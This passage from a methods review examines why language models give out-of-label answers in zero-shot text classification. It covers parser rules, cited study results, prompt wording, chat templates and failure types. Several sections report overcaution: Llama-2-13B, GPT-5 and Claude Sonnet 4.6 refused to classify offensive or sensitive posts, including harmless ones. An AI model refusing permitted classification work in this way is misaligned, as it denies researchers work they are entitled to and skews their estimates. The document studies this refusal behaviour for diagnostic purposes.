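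Schlicht and colleagues' results set an upper limit on how often Llama 3, Mixtral and GPT-4o gave out-of-label responses to conspiracy posts. Their parser recorded these responses as "no", so each one counted as a miss. The out-of-label rate on conspiracy posts therefore can't be higher than the share of those posts that the model missed, or 1 minus recall. The table gives this limit for the short prompt and for the longer one with a definition, both under greedy decoding.

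| Model | Ebola (short / long) | Zika (short / long) | COVID-19 (short / long) | Monkeypox (short / long) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 2.8% / 9.9% | 3.1% / 7.1% | 6.0% / 8.7% | 4.4% / 8.3% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 26.8% / 15.5% | 28.4% / 11.6% | 12.1% / 11.9% | 22.2% / 16.3% |
| GPT-4o | 3.5% / 17.6% | 8.9% / 23.1% | 4.7% / 9.5% | 4.4% / 13.5% |

With the short prompt, Llama 3 and GPT-4o must have begun with "yes" on at least 91% of the conspiracy posts in every dataset, so at most 9% of their responses to those posts were out-of-label. The true rates are probably far below these limits, because many of the misses will have been plain "NO" answers. GPT-4o's limits are higher with the long prompt, but this is more likely because it applied a stricter standard for saying YES than because it broke the format more often. The limits don't cover the harmless posts, where the parser recorded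 an out-of-label response as a correct "no".

Mixtral's limits are too high to show whether it kept to the format. Its recall on the Ebola conspiracy posts also ranged from 37% to 76% across five wordings of the short prompt, while Llama 3's ranged from 94% to 97%. Mixtral may have scored lower with some wordings because they led it to open with a preamble, which the parser recorded as "no".

The version with 37% recall must also have had the highest precision, 52%, because no other combination fits the published averages and ranges. If preambles had appeared regardless of what the post said, they would have removed correct and incorrect YES answers in similar proportions and left precision roughly unchanged. It seems more likely that this wording made Mixtral more selective in answering YES. However, preambles that appeared mainly on doubtful posts could have had the same effect, and only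 the raw responses would show which happened.

The longer prompt also affected the families differently. GPT-4o's average first-token probability rose from 92–93% to 97–98%, while those of Llama 3 and Mixtral fell on all four diseases. A prompt tested on one family may therefore not work equally well on another, although first-token probability doesn't directly measure format failures.

### Newer models

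Newer models probably break the format less often than older ones, but these studies provide only weak evidence of that. On the hate speech pairs, GPT-3.5 Turbo had about three failures and GPT-4o had none, a difference that could easily be chance. Schlicht and colleagues also ran GPT-3.5 on the monkeypox posts. With the short prompt, its misses put the upper limit on its rate of format failures at 9.1%, compared with 4.4% for GPT-4o, but GPT-3.5's actual rate may not have been higher.

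Münch and colleagues tested 57 models, including some from 2025 such as GPT-5 and Grok-4. On average across the models, 0.3% of results had no usable answer. If the 38 failures were spread evenly, each model would have fewer than one in its 200 results, but if they all came from one model, that model's failure rate would be 19%.

The accuracy figures limit how often a few of the models could have broken the format. GPT-5-nano gave the right answer for 99.5% of the invented species and hallucinated on the other 0.5%, so it had no format failures. With 200 results, zero failures is still compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 2%. GPT-5 was right 97.5% of the time, so it broke the format on at most 2.5% of the names. Grok-4 was right 96.0% of the time, so its limit is 4.0%.

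Recent models don't always have a low rate of format errors, as the results for Gemma-4 and Qwen3.6 in the audit by Berriche and colleagues show. A very high rate from a capable new model is a reason to check the token limit, the stop sequence and the parser before attributing the errors to the model.

GPT-5 and Grok-4 are more than a year old, so for a model released in the second half of 2026, a pilot on about 300 typical posts is a better guide than any of these figures.

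### Which rates can be compared

The safest comparisons are between models in the same study, with the same texts, prompt and scoring rule, and comparisons between studies are much less reliable. GPT-4o's rate of format failures has a minimum of 0% in one study and a maximum of 8.9% in another with a short prompt, so the two figures don't conflict. They also don't show that conspiracy posts cause more format failures than hate speech. For the same reason, Mixtral's higher limits don't prove that it breaks the format more often than Llama 3.

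These figures are not comparable to hallucination rates that measure false content. For example, *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* treats "I don't know" as an expression of uncertainty, not a hallucination, but under the prefix rule it is out-of-label.

The prompts also differ. The conspiracy prompt had no label for doubtful posts, and the bacteria prompt had four answers, including one for unknown species. Adding an Unclear label could reduce failures, or increase them by encouraging models to explain their answers. The figures below can't show which effect is larger, so they are only a rough guide to how often models would break the format with a Yes, No or Unclear prompt.

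| Models | Study and task | What the figure counts | Figure | How it relates to the out-of-label rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN-T5, four sizes | Di Bonaventura and colleagues, hate speech | Failures on the altered sentence only | 0% to 2.1% | Minimum |
| FLAN-Alpaca, three sizes | Same | Same | 0% to 10.9% | Minimum |
| mT0, four sizes | Same | Same | 0% to 4.4% | Minimum |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Same | Same | 0.9% | Minimum |
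| GPT-4o | Same | Same | 0% | Minimum |
| DeepSeek LLM-7B | Same | All format failures | About 98% | Direct measure |
| Llama 3 70B | Schlicht and colleagues, conspiracy theories, short prompt | Missed conspiracy posts | 2.8% to 6.0% | Maximum, conspiracy posts only |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Same | Same | 12.1% to 28.4% | Maximum, conspiracy posts only |
| GPT-4o | Same | Same | 3.5% to 8.9% | Maximum, conspiracy posts only |
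| 57 models together | Münch and colleagues, invented bacteria | Results with no usable answer, including failed calls | 0.3% | Average, possibly after retries |
| GPT-5 | Same | All results other than a correct NA | 2.5% | Maximum, possibly after retries |
| Grok-4 | Same | Same | 4.0% | Maximum, possibly after retries |

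## What models write instead of a label, and which texts provoke it

Models with similar hallucination rates can need different repairs. Verma (2026), in *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, asked nine models for short structured records and checked each record against a schema that listed required fields and limits. GPT-4o mini failed on 13.6% of attempts, mostly by writing identifiers in the wrong pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed on 15.7%, mostly by exceeding the length limits, and GPT-4o failed on 16.0%, mostly by returning the schema itself instead of a record. Raising the length limits would have removed most of Claude Sonnet 4.6's failures but few of GPT-4o's.

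A prompt that asks for one word can fail in fewer ways, but a researcher should still read the out-of-label responses, sort them by type and work out the likely cause before changing anything.

### Drawing and sorting a sample

Checking the parser by hand already requires someone to read the rejected responses, so the same readers can sort them by type. A random sample of 100 is usually enough, because a type that makes up 3% of the failures has only about a 5% chance of being missed. The sample should also include some accepted responses that are longer than the label alone, because some failures begin with "Yes".

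If researchers store each response with its input text, the text's length and language, and the reason generation stopped, they can compare the texts that failed with those that received a label. If half of the failed texts have fewer than five words, but only 2% of all texts are that short, short texts are probably a trigger.

It helps to note every fault in a response, because fixing one may only expose another. Verma found 681 records that models had wrapped in a code fence, a pair of markers that make text display as code. Removing the fence produced a valid record in only 48% of cases, and most of the rest were also too long. Similarly, removing the asterisks from the classification response `**Based on the post, Yes**` still leaves a preamble before the label.

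They should also sort the responses without seeing any category code has assigned. Verma agreed with the code on 97% of failures when its category was visible, and on 69% of a later sample when it was hidden. The samples contained different mixes of failures, and many of the later disagreements were about lengths that are hard to judge by eye, so hiding the category probably explains only part of the drop.

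When there are thousands of failures to sort, a second model can do the first round. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026), a study in which models edited social media posts, reports that a Llama model detected refusals better than keyword or pattern matching.

### Five types of response

Dönmez, Vu and Falenska (2024) provide a useful set of types in *Please note that I'm just an AI*. They asked 16 models from seven families, ranging from OPT-IML with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-4, whether 4,529 online posts were offensive. All models ran at temperature 0. Each post appeared in three prompt templates. The first asked for "Yes" or "No", the second also asked for a brief explanation, and the third told the model to start with "Yes, because" or "No, because".

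Dönmez and colleagues used code to match the responses against lists of phrases and mark any that fitted neither answer as erroneous. They then read the erroneous responses, identified four common types and put the rest in a fifth group. The last column of the table below shows how the prefix rule would treat an example from each group.

| Type | Example | Prefix rule |
|---|---|---|
| Both labels | "Yes, the post is offensive", followed by "No, the post is not offensive" | Yes |
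| Refusal | "Please note that I'm just an AI" | out |
| Repetition of the input | The post again, then the request to assess it | out |
| Remark that the post is hypothetical | "Please note that the post is not a real post" | out |
| The rest | "Yes, I do play basketball" | Yes |

The prefix rule accepts two of these examples, so its hallucination rate would be lower than the error rate Dönmez and colleagues report. The basketball response is especially misleading because the model replied to the post as if it were a question, and the parser would record the reply as a judgement that the post is offensive.

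Llama-2-13B failed far more often than any other model. Averaged over the three templates, close to 80% of its responses were erroneous, including about 48% that were refusals and about 10% that repeated the input. The refusal rate ranged from roughly 34% to 63% depending on the template. The published precision and recall imply that, on the main set of 4,347 posts, about 89% of responses were erroneous with the plain Yes or No template, 80% with the second template and 68% with the third. Only the second and third templates invited an explanation, so that invitation doesn't account for the failures.

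The smaller and larger Llama 2 models had much lower error rates, so neither model family nor the number of parameters explains the result. The Dolly models often gave both labels, Falcon-40B refused about 5% of the time, and Vicuna-33B repeated the input in about 4% of responses. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 each failed on a single post.

Vicuna-7B had almost no erroneous responses, but with the plain template it correctly classified only 1% of the offensive posts in the main set because it output "No" for nearly every post. Repairing the output format will not fix this classification problem.

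One response with both labels began by calling the post inoffensive, then wrote a second post and labelled it offensive. The model seems to have treated the text as a list of labelled posts and continued it. Stopping generation after the first label would remove the extra text. If a model instead gives reasons for both labels on the same post, the post may be ambiguous, and allowing an Unclear label is a better remedy.

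### Refusals and the content that triggers them

Many refusals seem to happen because a model mistakes a request to judge offensive text for a request to produce it. Developers train models to decline harmful requests, and a classification prompt shares vocabulary with those requests because it contains the whole post, including any insults. Philosophers distinguish between using a word and mentioning it, and the prompt only mentions the insults. In an example from Dönmez and colleagues, a model stated its judgement while declining the task, saying that it could not answer the question because "it contains profanity and is offensive".

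Their results fit this explanation. Llama-2-13B failed even more often on the 1,522 posts that contained a word from a list of profanities than on the other posts. But offensive content can't be enough on its own to cause failures, since the GPT models almost never failed on the same posts.

Refusals also appear to be more common when the task involves writing. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) asked nine models to rewrite hateful or offensive posts in inoffensive language. Refusal rates ranged from 2.7% to 32.5%, depending on the model and the dataset. They were highest on HateXplain, and the paper suggests this is because posts in that dataset name social groups more often. GPT-3.5 refused to rewrite 19.4% of the HateXplain posts. When Di Bonaventura and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 Turbo to classify posts from HateXplain, it kept to the format 99.6%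 of the time. The gap is large, although the studies may have used different versions of the model and different selections of posts.

A recent model can still refuse a classification task. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *More Than Sum of Its Parts*, asked nine models to classify posts combining an image with text. GPT-5 refused 261 of 1,178 posts, or 22%. The other eight models, including GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o, refused less than 1%. In the earlier test with invented bacteria, GPT-5 broke the format on at most 2.5% of names, so a low rate on harmless material is a poor guide to how a model will respond to hateful posts.

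Sun and colleagues labelled the text, the image and the combined post separately. Of the 261 posts GPT-5 refused, 204 had text that was hateful when read alone. In 90 of those 204, the combined post was not hateful, for instance because it quoted an insult to condemn it. GPT-5 refused only one post in which the text, the image and the combination were all harmless. This suggests that the wording of a post triggered many refusals even when its overall meaning was acceptable.

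The label itself may also contribute to refusals. In *Long Live Fine-Tuning* (Lee, Tian and colleagues, 2026), models sorted 900 Reddit comments on three false or misleading claims, about water ownership, bleach as a COVID-19 cure and gang tattoos, into "spreads misinformation", "corrects misinformation" and "provides neutral or unrelated commentary". Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to label five comments (0.6%), and no other model refused any. An earlier version of Claude Sonnet labelled all five.

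Lee and colleagues suggest that safety training made Claude Sonnet 4.6 reluctant to say that somebody "spreads misinformation" without strong evidence. With these labels, the model was also poor at identifying comments that supported the claims, and it did better with labels written for each topic. That fits their explanation, but five refusals are too few to confirm it. Almost all of the detection errors were valid but incorrect labels, so they were a much larger problem than the refusals and would not appear in a hallucination rate.

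Models can also fail to return a label for reasons other than sensitive content. In *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?*, Schäfer, Combs and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o and Claude rate how offensive or polite texts were. Claude failed to return a label three times, each time on a text that named famous actors. They attribute this to safeguards against reproducing copyrighted material.

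### Short texts, other languages and invented labels

GPT-4o failed 22 times in the same study, for different reasons. In eight cases, involving very short texts or questions, the model returned a request for more input instead of a rating. The prompt put the text directly after the instructions, so a short question could easily look like a message from the user rather than material to classify.

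In both GPT failures in the study by Dönmez and colleagues, the model replied that content was missing. GPT-3.5 Turbo received a post asking for the content of a tweet, preferably with a screenshot, and replied that it could not assess a post "without knowing its content". GPT-4 received the first line of a joke with no punchline and replied that the post was incomplete. A keyword search would probably count both responses as refusals, because they contain "cannot" or "can't". But telling the model that it is safe to discuss offensive content would not help with either. In the first case, the prompt needs to show more clearly where the post begins and ends. In the second, the objection was reasonable, and Unclear would have been a good answer if the prompt had allowed it.

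Before changing the prompt, the researcher should check that the text reached the model. An empty spreadsheet cell or an image-only post can produce the same request for more input.

GPT-4o's other 14 failures came from Polish texts in a dataset that was meant to be English. The model answered with Polish labels, although the prompt listed the labels in English. Schäfer and colleagues recorded all 25 failures by the two models as "not offensive" or "not polite", because they considered the number too small to matter and wanted to keep the same texts in every comparison. Translating the Polish labels would have preserved the model's judgements. For a multilingual dataset, a fixed list of translated labels is worth adding to the parser if a speaker of each language checks it.

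Invented labels are harder to repair. Münker, Kugler and Rettinger (2024), in *Zero-shot prompt-based classification*, asked FLAN-T5 and mT0 models to sort German tweets into five topics: democracy, the energy transition, migration, support for Ukraine and the economy. Models of every size invented topics not on the list, the smaller ones most often. Some responses were translations of the tweet or pieces of code. Münker and colleagues suspected that the symbols around the tweet looked like programming code and confused the models.

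Responses counted as correct only if they matched the label exactly, ignoring capitalization, so the scores don't distinguish between invented topics, badly formatted labels and wrong choices from the list. With one prompt, mT0 had F1 scores between 0.69 and 0.85 on four topics but 0.03 on the economy. It may have assigned the economy tweets to other topics or regularly written a different word for the economy. A near-zero score for one label is a reason to read the raw responses for that label first.

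An invented label sometimes shows that the label set is incomplete. If a model repeatedly answers "Satire" to posts that mock conspiracy theories, the researcher has to decide whether those posts belong under No or Unclear and say so in the prompt. If the invented labels are unrelated, a weak model is a more likely cause.

### Whether unfamiliar words cause failures

New slang might also make a model break the format, because the model has rarely seen the words. The 341 sentence pairs that Di Bonaventura and colleagues used offer a way to test this. The prompt asked the model to classify each sentence as "respectful" or "toxic". If *s*₁ is the original sentence and *s*₂ is the one with a new word such as "doomscrolling", the formula for their paired count is:

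rate = (1/*N*) × Σ **1**[*v*(*s*₂) = 1 and *v*(*s*₁) = 0]

As before, *v* is 1 for a response that breaks the format. *N* is the number of pairs, and **1**[…] is 1 when both conditions inside the brackets hold and 0 otherwise.

This formula gives DeepSeek LLM-7B a rate of 1.17%, although the model broke the format on at least one sentence in 98.82% of pairs. An appendix gives the share of altered sentences on which each model failed. Combining the three percentages shows how many pairs fall into each group. The table shows the five models with the most failures and is based on 340 pairs, which fits the percentages slightly better than 341.

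| Model | Failed only on the altered sentence | Failed only on the original | Failed on both | Failed on neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN-Alpaca-base | 13 | 6 | 15 | 306 |
| FLAN-Alpaca-large | 37 | 28 | 49 | 226 |
| FLAN-T5-small | 7 | 14 | 15 | 304 |
| mT0-small | 15 | 22 | 81 | 222 |
| DeepSeek LLM-7B | 4 | 4 | 328 | 4 |

The published hallucination rate uses only the first column of numbers. DeepSeek followed the format on 8 original sentences, so its rate could not have exceeded 2.4% even if it had failed on every altered sentence. It failed on the altered versions of 4 of those 8. The formula also understates mT0-small's failures, giving a published rate of 4.4% although the model broke the format on 28% of the altered sentences.

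DeepSeek's failures probably occurred because the study used the base version of the model, which has no instruction tuning and so tends to continue the prompt instead of answering it. Di Bonaventura and colleagues link to that version. If they ran it, switching to the instruction-tuned version would be a better first step than rewriting the prompt.

The table gives little support to the idea that new words cause failures. Across all 14 generative models in the study, models failed on only the altered sentence 85 times and on only the original 85 times. If new words caused failures, the first total would be higher. The equal totals don't support Di Bonaventura and colleagues' claim that the altered sentences mostly drive the failures. They suggest that changing one word can make an unreliable model start or stop following the format, as FLAN-Alpaca-large did in 65 of the 340 pairs.

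The source of the texts affected the failure rate much more than the new words did. With the same instruction, FLAN-Alpaca-large followed the format on at least 99.9% of texts in each of four standard hate speech datasets but failed on about 23% of the original Reddit sentences in these pairs. mT0-small's failure rate ranged from 31% to 74% across the four datasets. The study doesn't identify which features of the texts caused these differences, but the differences show why a pilot should use texts from the dataset the researcher wants to classify.

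### When failures fall mostly on one class

A low overall hallucination rate can hide a serious problem if the failures are concentrated in the class the researcher cares about. Suppose 100 of 1,000 posts support a conspiracy theory, the model returns 30 out-of-label responses, and every label it returns is correct. The hallucination rate is 3% in both rows below.

| | Conspiracy posts without a label | Other posts without a label | Conspiracy share of the labelled posts |
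|---|---|---|---|
| Failures spread evenly | 3 of 100 | 27 of 900 | 97 of 970 (10.0%) |
| Failures all on conspiracy posts | 30 of 100 | 0 of 900 | 70 of 970 (7.2%) |

In the second row, the model labelled only 70% of the conspiracy posts, and the estimated share of such posts is more than a quarter too low. If the failure rate fell to 1% but the remaining failures were all on conspiracy posts, a tenth of them would still go unlabelled.

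In the study by Sun and colleagues, GPT-5 refused 152 of the 462 hateful posts (33%) and 109 of the 716 others (15%). Hateful posts made up 39% of the test set but only 34% of the posts that GPT-5 classified. Researchers who dropped the refused posts would therefore underestimate how common hate was in the test set.

Most researchers don't know the true classes of their texts in advance, but they can label the failed texts and a random sample of all texts by hand, then compare how often each class appears. If 60% of the failed posts support a conspiracy theory but only 10% of the random sample do, the failures are concentrated in that class.

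### From the type of failure to a remedy

The table lists a first remedy for each type of failure. A good test applies one change to both the texts that failed and a random sample of texts that had worked, because a change that fixes refusals can cause failures elsewhere. Forcing the model to produce an allowed label will remove most of these types of failure but can hide their cause, so it is better to diagnose them first.

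| What the model writes | Likely cause | First remedy to try |
|---|---|---|
| A preamble before the label | Habit of answering in full sentences | Clearer format instruction, or constrained decoding |
| Both labels | Generation continues after the answer, or the text is ambiguous | Stop after the first label, or offer Unclear |
| A refusal of an offensive or sensitive text | Confusion between judging the text and producing it | Explain that the task is classification, or try another model |
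| A repeat of the prompt or post | Base model, very small model or wrong chat format | Use the instruction-tuned version with its own chat format |
| A remark that the post is hypothetical | The model comments on the post instead of judging it | Say that the post comes from a dataset and ask for the label alone |
| A request for more text | Empty, very short or question-like input | Check the input, then mark where the post begins and ends |
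| A reply to the post, such as "Yes, I do play basketball" | The model treats the post as a message to itself | Mark where the post begins and ends, and check accepted responses |
| An invented label | Gap in the label set, or a weak model | Define the doubtful cases, or use a stronger model |
| A label in another language | Input in that language | Add checked translations to the parser |
| An empty or unfinished response | Token limit or stop sequence | Correct the setting and run the text again |
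| Almost no valid labels on any text | Wrong model version, software setting or parser | Check all three before changing the prompt |

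## Choosing the wording of the prompt

Rewording the prompt is the easiest way to reduce format failures, but the choice of model often matters more. In *A Multimodal Large Language Model as an End-to-End Classifier*, Sng, Xiang and colleagues (2025) asked three models to score ultrasound images of 192 thyroid nodules on five features. Their basic prompt named the features and the range of points for each. The revised prompt defined every score, divided the task into steps and specified each line of the output.

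The revised prompt raised the share of valid responses only from 87.6% to 89.2%. This share varied far more between models, from 75% for LLaVA-Med, an open medical model, to 98.6% for OpenAI's o3. In most of the invalid responses, the model failed to interpret the image ("I am unable to view the image itself"), which a format instruction can't fix. The revised prompt also lowered accuracy on the overall risk category from 45% to 39.8%, so a prompt can improve the format while worsening the classification.

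### Where the instruction and the text go

Most prompts give the instruction first and the text second. With a long transcript, this puts the list of labels thousands of tokens before the response, and the prompt ends with the transcript. If the transcript ends with a question, the model may answer it instead of giving a label. Putting the request for a label after the text makes a label the more natural next word. Experiments that move only the instruction are hard to find, so this advice is based on how models generate text rather than on measured hallucination rates. A reasonable order is the definitions first, then the text, then the question with its labels.

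The prompt should also mark where the text begins and ends. In a tutorial on classifying mental health notes in *Practical Guide to Large Language Models for Information Extraction*, Saha and Edgcomb (2026) put each note in quotation marks under the heading "Clinical Note" to separate it from the instructions, but they don't report how many failures this prevented. Quotation marks can fail when the text contains quotation marks of its own, and code-like symbols may have confused the models that Münker and colleagues tested. A line of plain words before and after the text avoids both problems.

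### Asking for the label

The grammar of a request can change how often a model answers. In *Beyond Prompting*, Hinrichs, Iannone and Scandariato asked GPT-3.5 Turbo and the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 whether 154 pieces of Java code had security vulnerabilities. They phrased the same request ten ways, as five questions and five commands, none of which asked for a bare label. A person read the responses and marked "no answer" only when a response contained no clear verdict in any form, so the prefix rule would probably have rejected many more responses.

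Llama-2 gave no verdict 16% to 17% of the time when asked questions such as "Does the code below contain vulnerabilities?", and 23% to 31% of the time when given commands such as "Check the code below for any vulnerabilities". This may be because a command to check something can be answered with a report instead of a yes or no. GPT-3.5 showed the opposite pattern, giving no verdict on about 7% of the questions and 3% of the commands, so a wording that helps one model may not help another.

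Negative wordings can lead to many more responses without a verdict. Llama-2 gave no verdict on 88% of the code samples when the instruction was "Evaluate the code below for the freedom of vulnerabilities", compared with 23% for the positive version. This is a good reason to ask whether a post supports a conspiracy theory rather than whether it is free of one.

#### Naming the labels

The prompt should list the allowed labels exactly as the parser expects them and ask for only a label. In *The Atomic Instruction Gap*, Lim and Lim (2025) compared otherwise identical multiple-choice prompts with and without the instruction "Pick the correct option (A, B, C, or D). Respond with only the letter." Across 17 open instruction-tuned models, removing the instruction lowered average accuracy on a general knowledge test by 5.7 percentage points with letters as labels, 1.9 with numbers and 10.8 with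 Roman numerals, although the drop for letters was not statistically significant. Only exact matches counted as correct, so these drops include both format errors and wrong answers.

The choice of symbols mattered more than the instruction did. On a harder test, with the instruction in place, 98.8% of responses from 20 models were in the label set when the labels were numbers, compared with 51.2% for letters and 44.1% for Roman numerals. One Llama model with 8 billion parameters scored 99.8% with numbers and 15% with letters. Many of the failures were numbers given instead of the requested letters. When Lim and Lim accepted these too, the number of models with over 80% acceptable responses rose from 7 to 13. They ran all the models in compressed 4-bit form, which may have made the responses less reliable.

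These results give some support to Corso and colleagues' use of 1 and 0 as labels. But a digit has no meaning of its own, so a model can confuse which digit stands for which answer and still follow the format. Yes, No and Unclear are ordinary replies to a question, so they probably cause less trouble than arbitrary letters.

#### "Using one word"

Adding "Using one word" to a prompt should discourage preambles and explanations, but it doesn't prevent them all. *Cheap Learning* (Castro-González, Chung and colleagues, 2024) used the phrase in every zero-shot prompt for three GPT models. The table shows the prompt wordings for classifying abusive comments, with GPT-3.5's non-responses and macro F1.

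| Wording | Non-responses | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| "Using one word, does the internet comment contain toxic language, Yes or No?" | 21 | 0.733 |
| "Using one word, is this internet comment using toxic language, Yes or No?" | 13 | 0.684 |
| The first question with "abusive" for "toxic", after a sentence beginning "You are a researcher" | 19 | 0.802 |

The difference between 21 and 13 failures could be due to chance. The published counts don't show how many of the failures overlapped, but if none did, chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 23% of the time.

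The film reviews give clearer evidence. Castro-González and colleagues collected 855 recent reviews and report how many they could score under each wording. For GPT-3.5, 3 reviews are missing from the scored total when the prompt asked whether the review contained negative sentiment, "Yes or No", and 12 when it asked for "Positive" or "Negative". Regardless of how many reviews failed under both wordings, chance would produce a split this uneven less than 4% of the time. On an older set of reviews, the counts were 2 and 8. The non-responses quoted in the paper include "Neutral" and "Mixed", which are natural third options alongside "Positive" and "Negative". GPT-4 has no missing reviews under any wording.

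#### An "Answer:" cue

Some prompts end with "Answer:" so that the label is the obvious continuation. This works best with a base model. An instruction-tuned model may copy the cue and write "Answer: Yes", which the prefix rule rejects. The prompts in both *The Atomic Instruction Gap* and *Beyond Prompting* ended with such a cue, and many responses still had no usable label. Neither study tested the same prompts without the cue. Writing the start of the model's reply for it is a different technique that belongs with the decoding settings.

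### The chat template and the system message

An instruction-tuned model learns from conversations in which special markers show where each message begins and ends. Their arrangement is called the chat template. Commercial services apply it automatically, but a researcher who runs an open model on their own computer can easily leave it out. The model then receives the instruction as plain text and may continue it instead of replying.

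*Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy, 2026) tested the effect of the chat template on a security task, in which models assigned descriptions of threats to 5G networks to one or more of six categories. Five of the models had chat templates, and each classified six threats ten times per condition, with sampling. Without examples in the prompt, 6 of 300 responses (2%) were invalid with the template and 43 of 300 (14%) were invalid without it. The 8-billion-parameter models produced only 3 of these 49 invalid responses. Removing the template raised the invalid rate from 0% to 40% for the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 and from 10% to 27% for the 1-billion-parameter version.

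These percentages are rough because there were only six threats. The count of invalid responses also includes some that named a category but contradicted it in the explanation. The template didn't consistently improve the F1 score, so it mainly helped with the format. The template is still the first thing to check when a small local model writes long continuations.

Chat models also accept a system message, a standing instruction that comes before the user's message. The task description and label definitions fit well there because they stay the same for every post. Many researchers also use the system message to give the model a role, such as "You are a researcher". In *Cheap Learning*, GPT-3.5 scored best on abusive comments with a prompt that included a role sentence, but that prompt also replaced "toxic" with "abusive", so the role may not be the reason.

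Adding only the role sentence to the Yes or No question lowered GPT-3's macro F1 on the recent film reviews from 0.67 to 0.11. Answering every question with the rarer label would have scored about 0.21, so the model, or the code that read its answers, must have reversed many of the labels. A hallucination rate would not have revealed this problem, because 854 of the 855 reviews had a usable label. GPT-3 is a very old model, and the same addition lowered macro F1 by at most 0.05 for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

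### Defining the labels and offering Unclear

Definitions are mainly meant to improve the model's judgement, but they can also prevent format failures when a model writes a sentence because no label seems to fit. Saha and Edgcomb added explicit rules to their prompt after early versions gave wrong answers on notes that mentioned a denial or an old symptom. One rule allowed a No only when the patient denied suicidal thoughts and the note described no self-injury. The final model still missed a few notes in which a patient described self-injury but denied wanting to die.

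A definition can also move the boundary between labels in the wrong direction. In the thyroid study by Sng and colleagues, accuracy on a nodule's composition rose from 41.9% to 56.3% with the revised prompt, while accuracy on its shape fell from 84.9% to 49.6%. The revised prompt changed the definitions, the steps and the output format together, so the results don't show which change caused either effect. Changing one thing at a time avoids this problem.

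Castro-González and colleagues print seven non-responses, five of which would have suited an Unclear label. Three of the five are statements that the model could not determine whether the comment was abusive, and the other two are "Neutral" and "Mixed". Saha and Edgcomb recommend an "indeterminate" category that sends a note to a human reviewer. Neither study measured how many format failures such a label removes.

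The model may use Unclear for posts that are merely difficult or off topic, so the prompt should define the label narrowly, for example as a post that is too short, incomplete or ambiguous to judge, and state that off-topic posts are a No. If the model chooses Unclear for 20% of posts and human annotators choose it for 4%, the definition should be revised even if the hallucination rate is zero.

### Asking for JSON

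JSON is a standard text format for data, in which a label might appear as `{"label": "Yes"}`. The parser can then read a named field instead of searching through a sentence. Saha and Edgcomb specified no format in their baseline prompts, and the models placed their answers inside explanations. The researchers then required JSON and suggested remedies for any remaining format errors: ask for the structured output alone, forbid commentary, remove unnecessary fields and show a template of the expected response. They credit the fixed format with reducing errors but give no failure rates from before and after the change.

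*Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification* (2025) directly compared answer formats using a version of Mistral 7B fine-tuned for the task. F1 was 0.753 with single-letter codes, 0.785 with full label names and 0.850 with JSON. On a second task, which allowed several labels per text, the scores were 0.262, 0.277 and 0.838. The much larger gap on the second task suggests that JSON is most useful for lists of labels. Each score comes from a single training run, and F1 doesn't distinguish badly formatted answers from wrong labels, so the result is weak evidence about zero-shot prompts.

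For a one-word answer, JSON mostly adds punctuation that the model can get wrong, and models often wrap it in the code fences that Verma counted. JSON is more useful when the researcher needs several fields, or when the software can enforce its grammar during generation.

### Asking for reasoning first

Asking a model to reason before it answers is meant to improve difficult judgements. The model then generates its label from text that includes the reasoning. An explanation after the label can't affect the label in this way, but it leaves the label at the start of the response, as the prefix rule requires.

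Asking a weak model to reason first gives it more room to go off topic. When Hinrichs and colleagues added "Let's think step by step", Llama-2's average no-answer rate rose from 25% to 62%, while GPT-3.5's stayed at about 4% to 5%. Their follow-up request, "Therefore, the number of vulnerabilities is", may have made Llama-2's problem worse because it calls for a number rather than a Yes or No. Average F1 didn't improve for either model.

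Newer models seem to follow the required output format more reliably. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports valid-output rates for a task with the labels no, low, medium and high under four prompting strategies, one of which asked for reasoning. Overall, 98.5% of outputs were valid, and Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 100% under every strategy. The evaluation code accepted any output from which it could extract one label, which is more lenient than the prefix rule.

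A prompt that asks for reasoning should also ask for the label alone on the last line, and the parser should read that line. The token limit must leave room for the reasoning and the label. Many current models already reason before their visible reply, so asking for reasoning may only add tokens.

### Adding examples

Labelled examples show the model what a finished answer looks like, though classification is then no longer zero-shot. They can also lead the model to answer in the wrong format. In *FLARE*, Madhavan, Antonie and Scott (2025) had GPT-4 Turbo sort 900 texts about elections into six kinds of manipulation, such as Conspiracy and Trolling, and write a label followed by an explanation. They ran each text six times at temperature 1.0 and counted it as a failure if none of the six responses had the required form.

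| Prompt | Failed texts | Parsing errors | No response | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 13 (1.4%) | 0 | 13 | 0 |
| Two examples per category | 476 (52.9%) | 337 | 13 | 126 |
| Definitions, guiding questions and one example per category | 44 (4.9%) | 0 | 13 | 31 |

Madhavan and colleagues conclude that examples produced 38 times more failures. The ratio of the counts is closer to 37, but the more serious problem is that the parser may have caused many of these failures. It rejected "Classification: Conspiracy", which contains an allowed label after a harmless prefix. It also rejected "None" and "Not Applicable", which were outside the label set, although the prompt offered no category for texts without manipulation. The 337 parsing errors, 70.8% of the total, include both kinds, and the paper doesn't report how many of each.

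Even if a better parser had recovered all 337 of these failures, 139 would remain, nearly 11 times the number without examples. Some of those 139 are doubtful too. In one case that the paper prints, five of six annotators (apparently the six runs) chose the right category, but the code still recorded the text as inconclusive. The experiment shows that this combination of prompt and code worked badly, but not that GPT-4 Turbo answered outside the label set 38 times as often when given examples.

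Madhavan and colleagues suggest that the model copied prefixes and extra text from the examples in the second prompt. The third prompt also had examples but produced no parsing errors, so examples alone can't be the cause.

A similar mismatch may explain a rise in invalid responses in the 5G study. The instruction asked for the names of the applicable categories, but the four examples showed a string of initials, each marked with an X or an O. With the chat template in place, adding these examples raised the number of invalid responses from 6 to 58 of 300, all from the two smallest models. However, the examples improved F1 for most of the larger models.

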